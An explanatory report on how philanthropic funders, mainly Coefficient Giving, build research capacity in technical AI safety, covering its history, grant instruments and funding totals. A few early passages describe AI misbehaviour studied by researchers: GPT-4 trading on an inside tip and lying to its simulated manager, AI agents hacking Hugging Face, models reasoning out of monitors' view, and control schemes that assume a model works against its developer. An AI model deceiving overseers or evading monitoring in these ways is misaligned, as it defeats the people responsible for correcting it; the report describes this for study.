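# How Philanthropy Funds the Growth of Technical AI Safety Research

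## What does it mean to fund research capacity in AI safety?

Technical AI safety is research on how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to detect when they do not. It is distinct from work on law and policy, though the same donors often pay for both. The companies that train the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do a good deal of this research. Universities, charities and small research groups also do it, and much of their money comes from a few philanthropic funders. The largest of these is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly directs the money of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

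Much of the philanthropic funding in AI safety pays for training, fellowships and shared offices, so that more people will be able to run experiments, rather than for individual experiments. Funders call this field-building. They hope to enlarge the field's research capacity, meaning the researchers, mentors, managers, organisations, computing power and grantmakers it can put to work.

### What the researchers do

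Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model has learned by examining its insides. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Engineers can look up any of these numbers, but doing so doesn't show them how the model reaches its answers. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) describe an experiment in which researchers located features that stood for concepts such as deception and unsafe code in a medium-sized language model. Turning those features up or down changed the model's behaviour, but the researchers conceded that a dependable safety tool was still some way off. Without one, people who supervise AI systems rely heavily on the text a model writes while it reasons. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Levine (2026) notes that investigators used such transcripts to reconstruct how AI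 agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

Evaluations test a model for dangerous abilities or tendencies. Cybench, which Percy Liang at Stanford University created with Open Philanthropy's support, tests for abilities that matter in cyberattacks. To test for tendencies, researchers put a model in a situation where it could gain by misbehaving. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told GPT-4 that it was a stock trader who had to make money legally, then let it come across an inside tip. The model traded on the tip and gave its simulated manager a made-up explanation.

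Researchers in AI control assume that a model may already be working against its developer, and look for procedures that would prevent harm even if it is. For instance, a weaker model that the developer trusts might check a stronger model's code and send suspicious passages to a human.

These lines of work need different resources. Control experiments need capable models and enough computing power to run them many times. Some of the problems that Levine offers to mathematicians need almost no equipment. One concerns two programs that can read each other's source code, where each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Mathematicians have shown that the programs do cooperate, and now want to know how long a proof each must be prepared to search for.

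### Why each part of capacity can run short

The parts of research capacity are poor substitutes for one another. Suppose a fellowship has stipends for sixty newcomers but only fifteen mentors, who can each supervise three people. It can train forty-five people, and funding more stipends would not raise that number, but adding a mentor would raise it by three.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports a continuing shortage of researchers, with more promising projects than people available to work on them. Newcomers are often stopped by the difficulty of finding a mentor and a first research opportunity, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Teams also need managers. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, calls them "Amplifiers" in *Talent Needs of Technical AI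 Safety Teams*, meaning people who seldom originate research ideas but multiply what their colleagues get done.

Even when funding is available, a research organisation may not exist because nobody suitable has offered to found it. Computing power is the part of research capacity that money buys most directly, but a computing grant does not give outside researchers access to the internals of a company's unreleased model.

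Research capacity also includes grantmakers, the people who decide where the money goes. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving in May 2026, estimated that a new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that each unfilled post usually left such sums unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving was recruiting, so it had an incentive to make the job sound important. One reader, who had sometimes served as a temporary grantmaker for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, objected. This commenter named five organisations that could put another $10 million to good use and asked why they still had funding gaps. The reply gave four reasons. Two came from a shortage of staff time, as some grantees were waiting in a queue and others had found new uses for money since their last review. Hiring more grantmakers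 would not remove the other two, which were that some grantees want to limit their dependence on one donor and that some further spending, though useful, falls below Coefficient Giving's bar for cost-effectiveness.

Money alone does not produce mentors or managers, because both get their skill from years of doing the work. Mentors need to have carried research projects through, including some that failed, before they can tell newcomers which ideas to drop. A funder can offer a higher salary to attract a mentor from a company or another research group, which helps the new employer but does not increase the total number of experienced people. Hiring more juniors does not solve the problem either. In the same exchange about grantmakers, Coefficient Giving said that it hires some people straight from university, but only as many as its experienced managers can absorb. It now also trains some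 people through an apprenticeship. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises a stream in which fellows investigate grants alongside a mentor. The time needed to develop people is one reason to spend early. Organisations need months or years to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving estimates that a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

### Why donors pay for it

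The argument for philanthropy is that safety research can benefit people who never paid for it. If a research group publishes a reliable way to catch a model that deceives its users, every developer can adopt the method without limiting anyone else's use of it, and the public is safer too. Economists call this a public good and expect markets to supply too little of it, because whoever pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit.

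In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, Tuna says that companies face very strong commercial pressure to make AI more capable but have no comparable incentive to see that it enters use safely. She adds that a foundation can make bets that may fail because it answers to neither voters nor shareholders. She is describing her own foundation's role, but her claim about companies has some independent support.

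Delaney and colleagues looked at three incentives a company might have to pay for safety research: its reputation, present or expected regulation, and the usefulness of its products. All three are strong for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers are used to train it further. It began as a safety technique but also made chatbots much more helpful, so companies don't need donors to persuade them to fund it. The incentives are far weaker for multi-agent safety, the study of what goes wrong when AI systems interact. A failure between two companies' systems is not clearly a defect in either product.

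Taxpayers usually fund public goods, but governments acted on AI safety later than philanthropists did. Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI safety in 2015, while the government measures that Delaney and colleagues cite date from 2023 and 2024. These include an American executive order that required companies to share test results, the European Union's AI Act and Britain's AI Safety Institute.

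However, companies now do much of the research themselves. Delaney and colleagues found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and their count could not include work the companies kept private. Sixty of the papers dealt with human feedback, interpretability or robustness (keeping a system reliable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs). A donor who funds more work in these areas may be paying for research that a company would have funded anyway. Product incentives do not explain all of the companies' research choices. Customers see little of interpretability, yet it was the second-largest category. Most of those papers came from Anthropic, which Delaney and colleagues say may reflect the company's values and history.

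The public-good argument is strongest for work that companies have little reason to do. Delaney and colleagues picked out multi-agent safety, safety by design (building systems whose design ensures they are safe, for example with formal proofs) and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately build to misbehave so that they can test remedies on them). Together these accounted for three of the 80 papers, and AI control accounted for none. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, pioneered control with support from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving reports that the British institute now works on control as well, which is roughly what a donor would hope for, but this account comes from the donor itself. The count also dates from 2024, so these gaps may have closed since.

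Donors have a different reason to fund evaluations. A company that writes its own safety test may be tempted to make it easy, and so may an outside tester it hires, just as an auditor may go easy on a client. Delaney and colleagues therefore see value in government or philanthropic funding for evaluations, however much companies spend on them. They do not claim that a neglected subject is automatically worth funding, and they do not assess how promising each line of research is.

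### Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures

Good Ventures has no staff. When Tuna and Moskovitz began giving on a large scale, they worked with GiveWell, which evaluates charities, on a joint project to research causes and recommend grants. That project became Open Philanthropy, which separated from GiveWell in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It has stayed close enough to Good Ventures that Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* still uses the phrase "outsourced foundation staff".

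In practice, Coefficient Giving's employees investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures supplies the money if it agrees. When Good Ventures declines a grant, Coefficient Giving sometimes offers it to other donors. Legally, most of the staff work for two organizations that make no grants, a company that handles investigations and a nonprofit that does research, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. The grants come from several other entities, including a public charity and the Good Ventures Foundation. Tuna chairs the boards of both staff organizations and Moskovitz sits on both, so the couple hold two of the four seats on each.

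Coefficient Giving also advises other donors, and in 2025 it directed more than $200 million from them across all its causes. Good Ventures is still by far its largest partner, including in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

### The instruments

A funder's choice of instrument depends on which part of capacity it believes to be short.

| Instrument | What the funder does | Shortage it addresses |
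|---|---|---|
| Project grant | Pays for one named piece of work | A researcher's time or computing power |
| General support | Pays an organisation, which may spend the money on any part of its work | Managers, administration and stable organisations |
| Fellowship | Pays for a fixed period of research, usually under a mentor | Trained researchers |
| Call for proposals | Invites applications on topics it has listed | Researchers and ideas on neglected topics |
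| Prize | Pays for a result after someone delivers it | Solutions from people it could not have picked in advance |
| Regranting | Gives chosen individuals a budget to grant on their own judgement | Grantmakers, and knowledge of lesser-known applicants |
| Joint fund | Combines several donors' money under one set of decisions | Grantmakers, for donors who have none |
| Incubation | Finds a founder and helps to plan and start an organisation | Organisations and founders |

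Most of these can rely on people applying, but incubation usually requires what funders call active grantmaking, in which the funder decides what should exist and then looks for someone to build it. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, an earlier recruitment post, says that this takes far more staff time than reviewing renewals and incoming applications. Trying to relieve a shortage of organisations this way therefore puts more strain on a funder's grantmakers. Coefficient Giving moved towards active grantmaking anyway because important gaps had attracted no good applications, and its staff closed a call for proposals to make room for this work.

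### One researcher's path: an illustration

Marta is an invented software engineer, but the programmes and sums around her are real.

Marta starts with an online course from BlueDot Impact, which had trained more than 4,500 people by October 2025 with support from Open Philanthropy. Nobody at Open Philanthropy has heard of her, but she benefits from a grant it made to BlueDot before she applied.

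Next she wins a place at MATS, which had about 446 alumni when its co-director Ryan Kidd appeared on *The Cognitive Revolution* podcast, in the episode "Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community". In her project, she studies whether a model's written reasoning matches what it then does. Again, the funder pays the programme, which chooses her. How many people it can choose depends on its mentors as well as its budget.

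Marta finishes the fellowship with a promising result but no job, so she applies for funding in her own name. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* reported that the platform grantmaking.ai ran a $1 million round in the summer of 2026, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000. She could also apply to an AI company for computing power. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is the first time a grantmaker reads one of her proposals, so a shortage of grantmakers would now mean a long wait for her.

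After the project ends, a nonprofit hires her. A donor's general support pays her salary, though the grant isn't earmarked for her work. She spends several years there, at first under close supervision and later supervising two fellows herself. The donor can keep the nonprofit solvent during those years but can do little to shorten them.

By then Marta has noticed that no organisation does the kind of testing she thinks most urgent. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which opened in September 2026, is a call for founders with ideas like hers. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* lists the terms as up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale, with more for exceptional teams. If such an offer is still open, she can apply, or a grantmaker who has spotted the same gap may approach her first. With a grant, she can buy computing power within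 weeks. She will also need a research manager and two or three senior researchers, and if she hires them from other safety groups, the field will gain an organisation but no experienced people.

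## How did philanthropic funding for AI safety begin?

When Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant in 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit, had relied on donations since its founding in 2000. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI spent several of its early years mainly writing about the dangers of advanced AI, trying to persuade influential thinkers and helping to run a conference, the Singularity Summit. Technical research became its main work only in 2013.

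### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and its donors

The institute had many small donors, but most of its revenue came from a few large ones, according to *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of its tax filings for 2002 to 2009. In 2007, three men gave a total of $323,000: Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. The institute's reserves would not have covered a year's spending, and in 2009 it reported losing $118,803 to theft.

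Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later ran Open Philanthropy, interviewed the institute's staff in early 2011. Karnofsky (2011) recorded spending of about $500,000 a year and income of $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. The staff had no immediate plans for more money. They saw their work as preparation for building a safe AI themselves, which they thought might one day cost several million dollars a year.

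Karnofsky agreed with the institute's staff that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but he doubted that they had the right team or approach. He said he would wait for achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as publications or commercially viable inventions. He also did not accept that enormous stakes were reason enough to endorse the institute, however small its chance of success, and the staff agreed that this would be a bad reason to donate.

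After changing its name, the institute raised more from its supporters. MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013) reported that the institute had raised $400,000 in its largest fundraiser until then, and MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014) reported slightly more, from over 100 donors. The next summer, MIRI raised $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400 each (MIRI, 2015). The total was roughly two-fifths of the year's income, which Open Philanthropy put at $1.6 million.

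Later donors gave much larger sums. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, reports 4,813 contributors over the institute's history. It lists total contributions of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation and $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy.

### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition

Until 2015 no funder had run an open competition for academic research on AI safety. In January of that year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit then less than a year old, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for such research. Many AI researchers signed it, including the founders of DeepMind. Elon Musk said their agreement had persuaded him, and he committed $10 million.

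The institute put $6 million of this into a first call for proposals. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that nearly 300 applicants responded and that the institute chose 37 teams, planning to award them about $7 million. Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives the total as $6.5 million. One team, under Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon University, planned to make AI systems explain their decisions to people. Other winners studied how AI might learn human preferences, and MIRI also won a grant. The call also covered economics and policy. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $136,000 for a study of human control over AI weapons and $1.5 million for a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run.

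Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, the difference between Musk's $6 million and the total. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives two reasons: good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded, and rejection might have put talented academics off the subject just as they were first considering it. Open Philanthropy's money also kept projects lasting one or two years from leaving some of Musk's gift unspent, since his gift had to go out in equal parts over three years.

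Open Philanthropy assessed the results eighteen months after the projects began. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy judged four of the 37 projects particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine seemed promising enough that it might have funded them itself. Eight grants had gone to people and groups in effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good per dollar or hour. Open Philanthropy thought these recipients would probably have done similar work anyway.

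The papers are weak evidence that the field had grown, because Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some applicants were presenting their existing research as safety research. The assessment was also not independent, because Daniel Dewey, one of the two staff members whose impressions it reports, had helped the Future of Life Institute run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy. His colleague Howie Lempel thought the money was well spent but was less sure about the large amount of time he had put in.

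The budgets were also small. Many projects averaged about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. Finalists had heard that they stood a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000, and GiveWell suspected that this had driven away some strong proposals from leading institutions. It might also help explain why the winners included little work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies today's AI models.

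The competition and the open letter may have influenced government funders. An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, contacted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy could not tell whether the competition itself had played any part.

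### The Berkeley centre and the MIRI grants

Russell also received the first large grant that Open Philanthropy made after it chose AI risk as a major priority for 2016. In August of that year, it recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. Russell co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks, and Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks it worried about. It hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make safety a normal part of AI research and give curious researchers somewhere to learn about it. It was also studying how philanthropists had built other fields, and had the impression that those who succeeded had very often created academic centres.

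The case that this money made a difference is fairly strong, because Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American military's research agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but he had committed most of it or soon would. Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast that others could check, giving a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation among at least some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

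Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records a further $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in 2019. A renewal in January 2021 provided $11,955,246 over five years to expand research and student training, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. The funder was evidently satisfied, since it roughly doubled the annual sum, but its satisfaction is not an outside evaluation.

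Open Philanthropy found MIRI much harder to judge. In 2016 MIRI submitted five recent results that it considered among its best, all theoretical. Four dealt with how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, seven professors and a graduate student reviewed the work, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led within twenty years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly.

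MIRI had told Open Philanthropy in advance that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion, whether or not the research was going well. If that was right, the poor reviews were weaker evidence against the work than they seemed. But one could make the same argument for any research programme that outsiders found unconvincing.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its verdict and wanted the field to include people who thought differently from everyone else. It also wanted to acknowledge MIRI's early work in describing the problem and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. Even so, the grant was the largest MIRI had ever received, and MIRI hoped to double its research team with help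 from other donors (MIRI, 2016).

A year later Open Philanthropy raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, or about half of MIRI's budget. The main new evidence came from one machine learning researcher, whom Open Philanthropy regarded as outstanding and who gave a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning those probabilities. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a real chance that the research would prove extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* describes a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years, which a committee recommended.

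### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. The grant was more than five times the size of the founding grant to the Berkeley centre. It was for general support, and OpenAI was then working mostly on making AI more capable. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, was to oversee its work on safety and governance.

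Open Philanthropy (2017) expected to gain more from this partnership than from anything the money paid for. It reasoned that transformative AI might arrive within twenty years, and that a few leading developers, most likely OpenAI and DeepMind, would then have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on safety. Karnofsky could encourage safety research from inside OpenAI, and a developer that took such research seriously would make it more respectable elsewhere. The partnership also seemed more adaptable than funding one line of research, since nobody could predict what the field would need in ten years.

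OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the much larger arrangement. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI's office about once a week. Open Philanthropy said it would ask each year whether the partnership had led OpenAI to do anything differently, and would conduct a fuller review before any renewal.

The announcement also disclosed close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were OpenAI researchers, technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky's housemates. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. (The Amodeis later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.) Readers could take these disclosed ties into account, but the decision was still not independent of them. Open Philanthropy said it had identified the leading developers largely based on its technical advisers' views, and two of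 those advisers worked for one of the developers.

Critics responded within weeks. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else from the deal, and that the obvious candidate was recognition as a safety-minded organisation. He called this "mutual validation".

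As OpenAI grew, the criticism became more serious. Some people concluded that OpenAI had made the world less safe by speeding up AI development, and that Open Philanthropy had given it money and respectability when it was young. They also asked what the board seat had achieved. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have existed without the grant. According to one account, OpenAI's leaders offered the seat as a friendly invitation and would have managed perfectly well if Open Philanthropy had declined. Karnofsky, according to the same account, kept safety and governance on the agenda and pressed his fellow leaders to spend time on them. Specific achievements may be legally difficult to discuss, and it is hard to show what any one board member changed.

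These replies answer only part of the criticism. If OpenAI did not need the money, Open Philanthropy bears little responsibility for OpenAI's existence, but Hoffman's objection becomes stronger, because the endorsement then mattered more to OpenAI than the cash. Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important, as was clear soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. There is much less public evidence for its other prediction, that a board seat would change what OpenAI did. If five people like Russell had been available to lead them, the same $30 million could have founded five centres like Berkeley's.

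### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, AI safety appeared to have a second very large funder. In February, the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the Future Fund. According to EA Forum's *Future Fund*, the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million by the end of the year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI in 2016, ran the fund with four colleagues. They funded work on AI, pandemics and other subjects they thought important for humanity's long-term future.

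The Future Fund worked much faster than Open Philanthropy had. It gave people three weeks to apply to its open call, received more than 1,700 applications and funded 69. It also tried regranting, in which individuals chose grants from budgets that were typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars. FTX Future Fund (2022) explained that large funders do not always know about the best opportunities, and hoped that people with other contacts would find them. The fund began with 21 regrantors and had more than 100 by April. Regrantors sent their choices to the fund's staff, who checked mainly for conflicts of interest and possible harm and usually answered within 72 hours.

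By June 2022 the Future Fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*, which cites Reuters. About $20 million of this went to 76 awards for AI. Regrantors, individuals who decided how to grant some of the fund's money, chose 60 of those awards. The staff thought the open call had gone reasonably well, though somewhat worse than they expected, and planned to review the regranting that autumn.

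In November 2022, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. The company could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy. The Future Fund shut down the same month. Some people had accepted grants and made plans around them but had not yet received the money. A researcher might have left a job or hired an assistant because of a grant that would now not be paid.

Grantees that the Future Fund had already paid risked having to return the money. When an American company goes bankrupt, its new managers can try to recover payments, including gifts, that it made while insolvent, to repay its creditors. They can usually go back at least two years, which covered the Future Fund's whole existence. In December 2022 FTX's new managers invited recipients to return money voluntarily and reserved the right to sue those who did not. They warned that giving an equivalent sum to charity would not stop them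 from seeking repayment. A nonprofit that had already spent its grant on salaries might therefore owe money it no longer had, and one with grant money left could not be confident that it was safe to spend.

Recipients also faced an ethical problem, because the money might rightfully have belonged to FTX's customers. The Deep Dive found that recipients were still struggling with these questions months later. The Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit that Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI, decided to return its grant. Few organisations had enough other income to do the same without cutting their work.

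Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding, but it did not try to replace everything the Future Fund had promised. It paused most new commitments in this area while it decided how much more selective it needed to be. Projects that either funder might have supported in the spring of 2022 were now competing for money from Open Philanthropy alone, which had raised its standards.

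## Who pays for AI safety research now?

Philanthropists gave roughly $500 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give more than three times as much in 2026. Eleven funders account for these totals, and Coefficient Giving gives more than the other ten combined. By comparison, the FTX Future Fund had awarded about $20 million for AI by June 2022.

The table's figures for Coefficient Giving come from the organization itself. Most of the others are rough estimates based on public statements, and some include work other than technical research.

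| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Its own forecast in September |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | $350 million | Growth from January to June, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A guess at AI safety's part of $1 billion for all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A job advertisement |
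| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million | Its own announcement |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | Rough estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Rough estimate |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10 million | No estimate | – |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Giving from January to June, doubled |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | No estimate | – |
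| BlueDot Impact | None | $4 million | Its plan to give ten times its first $400,000 |

AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports, and it receives a growing share of the budget. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts total giving in 2025 at over $1 billion, so AI safety received about a third. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the organisation was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, about half of which would go to AI safety.

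Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors on which grants to make, but also runs its own funds. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about a quarter of OpenAI. The foundation's "AI resilience" programme, run by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, funds work on AI misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems and whether AI systems can be harmed. It also gives to animal welfare, so its $100 million may not all be for AI.

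The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Most of its grants aim to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and Tallinn's priorities include legal limits on AI development as well as technical safeguards. Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, chooses grants by the same method as the fund but plans four rounds a year. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mainly supports academics. *Funding* (2026), a directory of grant programmes, lists Schmidt Sciences grants of up to $5 million for research on understanding and controlling the most capable AI systems.

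The remaining funders are much smaller. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps. Manifund is a public platform whose regrantors can get money to a project within days. The Long-Term Future Fund gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000. BlueDot Impact began making small, quick grants in 2026.

### Why the totals disagree

Four figures are in circulation for Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants, and all could be right because each covers a different set of grants. Coefficient Giving granted over $1 billion across all causes. Its publicly listed grants from the two funds most relevant to AI safety total about $400 million. It reports $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building, up from $168 million in 2024. Its technical safety team alone made at least $150 million in grants, according to MATS.

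The public list probably gives a higher figure than Coefficient Giving's own because one of the two funds covers global catastrophic risks in general. But the list also omits grants that Coefficient Giving has not published, so its total could be too low as well as too high. The $351 million is the better figure for research capacity as a whole, while the $150 million is a better starting point for estimating how much went to research projects and research groups.

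Funders also count their funding by different dates. Coefficient Giving counts money in the year it commits it, even if the work takes several years. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, and expects to commit $1 billion in 2026. Some of the year's largest grants run for two or three years, so only part of that $1 billion will pay for work done in 2026.

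In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI grants in general in 2026, plus more from dozens of other funders they advise. This is separate from the September forecast of $1 billion, which covers only technical safety, security and field-building but includes money from any funder.

Adding funders' totals together can count the same dollar twice. For example, the research nonprofit FAR.AI makes grants to academics and independent researchers. According to its programme description, *Grantmaking*, the money came from a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Adding FAR.AI's grants to Open Philanthropy's would overstate the total by up to $12 million.

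The table has the same problem. Moskovitz, Tallinn and the Long-Term Future Fund have all put money into Lightcone Commons, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some grants through Manifund, and Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot. These overlaps matter little, because even if every dollar from Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot had come from another funder in the table, the 2026 total would be less than 2% too high. Donors who take advice from both Longview and Coefficient Giving could cause a larger error, since both organizations might report the same gift as money they had directed.

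In March 2026, Julian Hazell estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide were directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and would soon direct more than $1 billion. The table's totals fit this estimate, which serves as a rough check on them.

### How much comes from Coefficient Giving

The 2025 column totals $505 million, about 70% of it from Coefficient Giving. If the $400 million figure from Coefficient Giving's public grant list were used instead, its share would be 72%. The 2026 total is about $1.78 billion, counting Coefficient Giving at exactly $1 billion and the Survival and Flourishing Fund at the middle of its range. Coefficient Giving's share would then be 56%.

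Even if the other ten funders had given 50% more in 2025 than estimated, Coefficient Giving would still have supplied 60% of the total.

The drop to 56% is much less certain. Longview and the OpenAI Foundation account for $600 million of the $780 million expected from funders other than Coefficient Giving, and the estimates for both are guesses. The Longview estimate assumes that its donors will give as much in the second half of the year as in the first, but a few large gifts could explain the growth so far. The OpenAI Foundation estimate assumes that it will divide $1 billion equally among its four causes, and much of its AI programme is not technical safety. If each gives half as much as estimated, Coefficient Giving's share will be 68%, about the same as in 2025. The share would also be higher than 56% if Coefficient Giving gives well over $1 billion.

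These are shares of what eleven philanthropic funders give. They leave out governments and the AI companies' own research, so Coefficient Giving's share of all spending on AI safety must be lower.

Smaller projects also have more choice of funders than the percentages suggest. In 2025 Manifund made 234 grants, compared with 226 on Coefficient Giving's public list, with less than a fiftieth of the money. A researcher who needs $25,000 can apply to several funders, but an organisation that needs $20 million a year has few options, since only four funders in the table gave that much in total in 2025.

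Coefficient Giving's growth may increasingly depend on new donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz are approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace of giving that would use up their fortune instead of leaving a permanent foundation. Many of the potential new donors own shares in AI companies.

### What AI shareholders have promised

Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025. Anthropic's founders have pledged about $112 billion to charity but have not yet chosen recipients for most of it. Berger projects about $40 billion a year in new giving, but this depends on how much AI companies are worth and how quickly their shareholders give.

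Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its initial public offering raised about $93.5 billion at $83 a share, according to Anthropic (2026). Nearly all of this went to Anthropic, and existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of shares, so the offering directly produced little money for charity. It matters because it gave shareholders, and any charities they give shares to, a public market in which to sell. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

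The largest pledge comes from Anthropic's seven founders, who say they will give away 80% of their shares. Employees have made pledges too, and about half of them take part in Anthropic's gift-matching programme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Anthropic adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee gives, and one for each a newer employee gives. It has reserved more than 550 million shares for this, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which cites TechCrunch.

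Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approve. Its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50%. The pledge is larger than everything Coefficient Giving has given to date, but it may do little for outside safety researchers. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) names help for workers affected by AI as an example of what the fund could support, and says that the company does its safety research in-house. The fund is also a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so Anthropic keeps control of the money.

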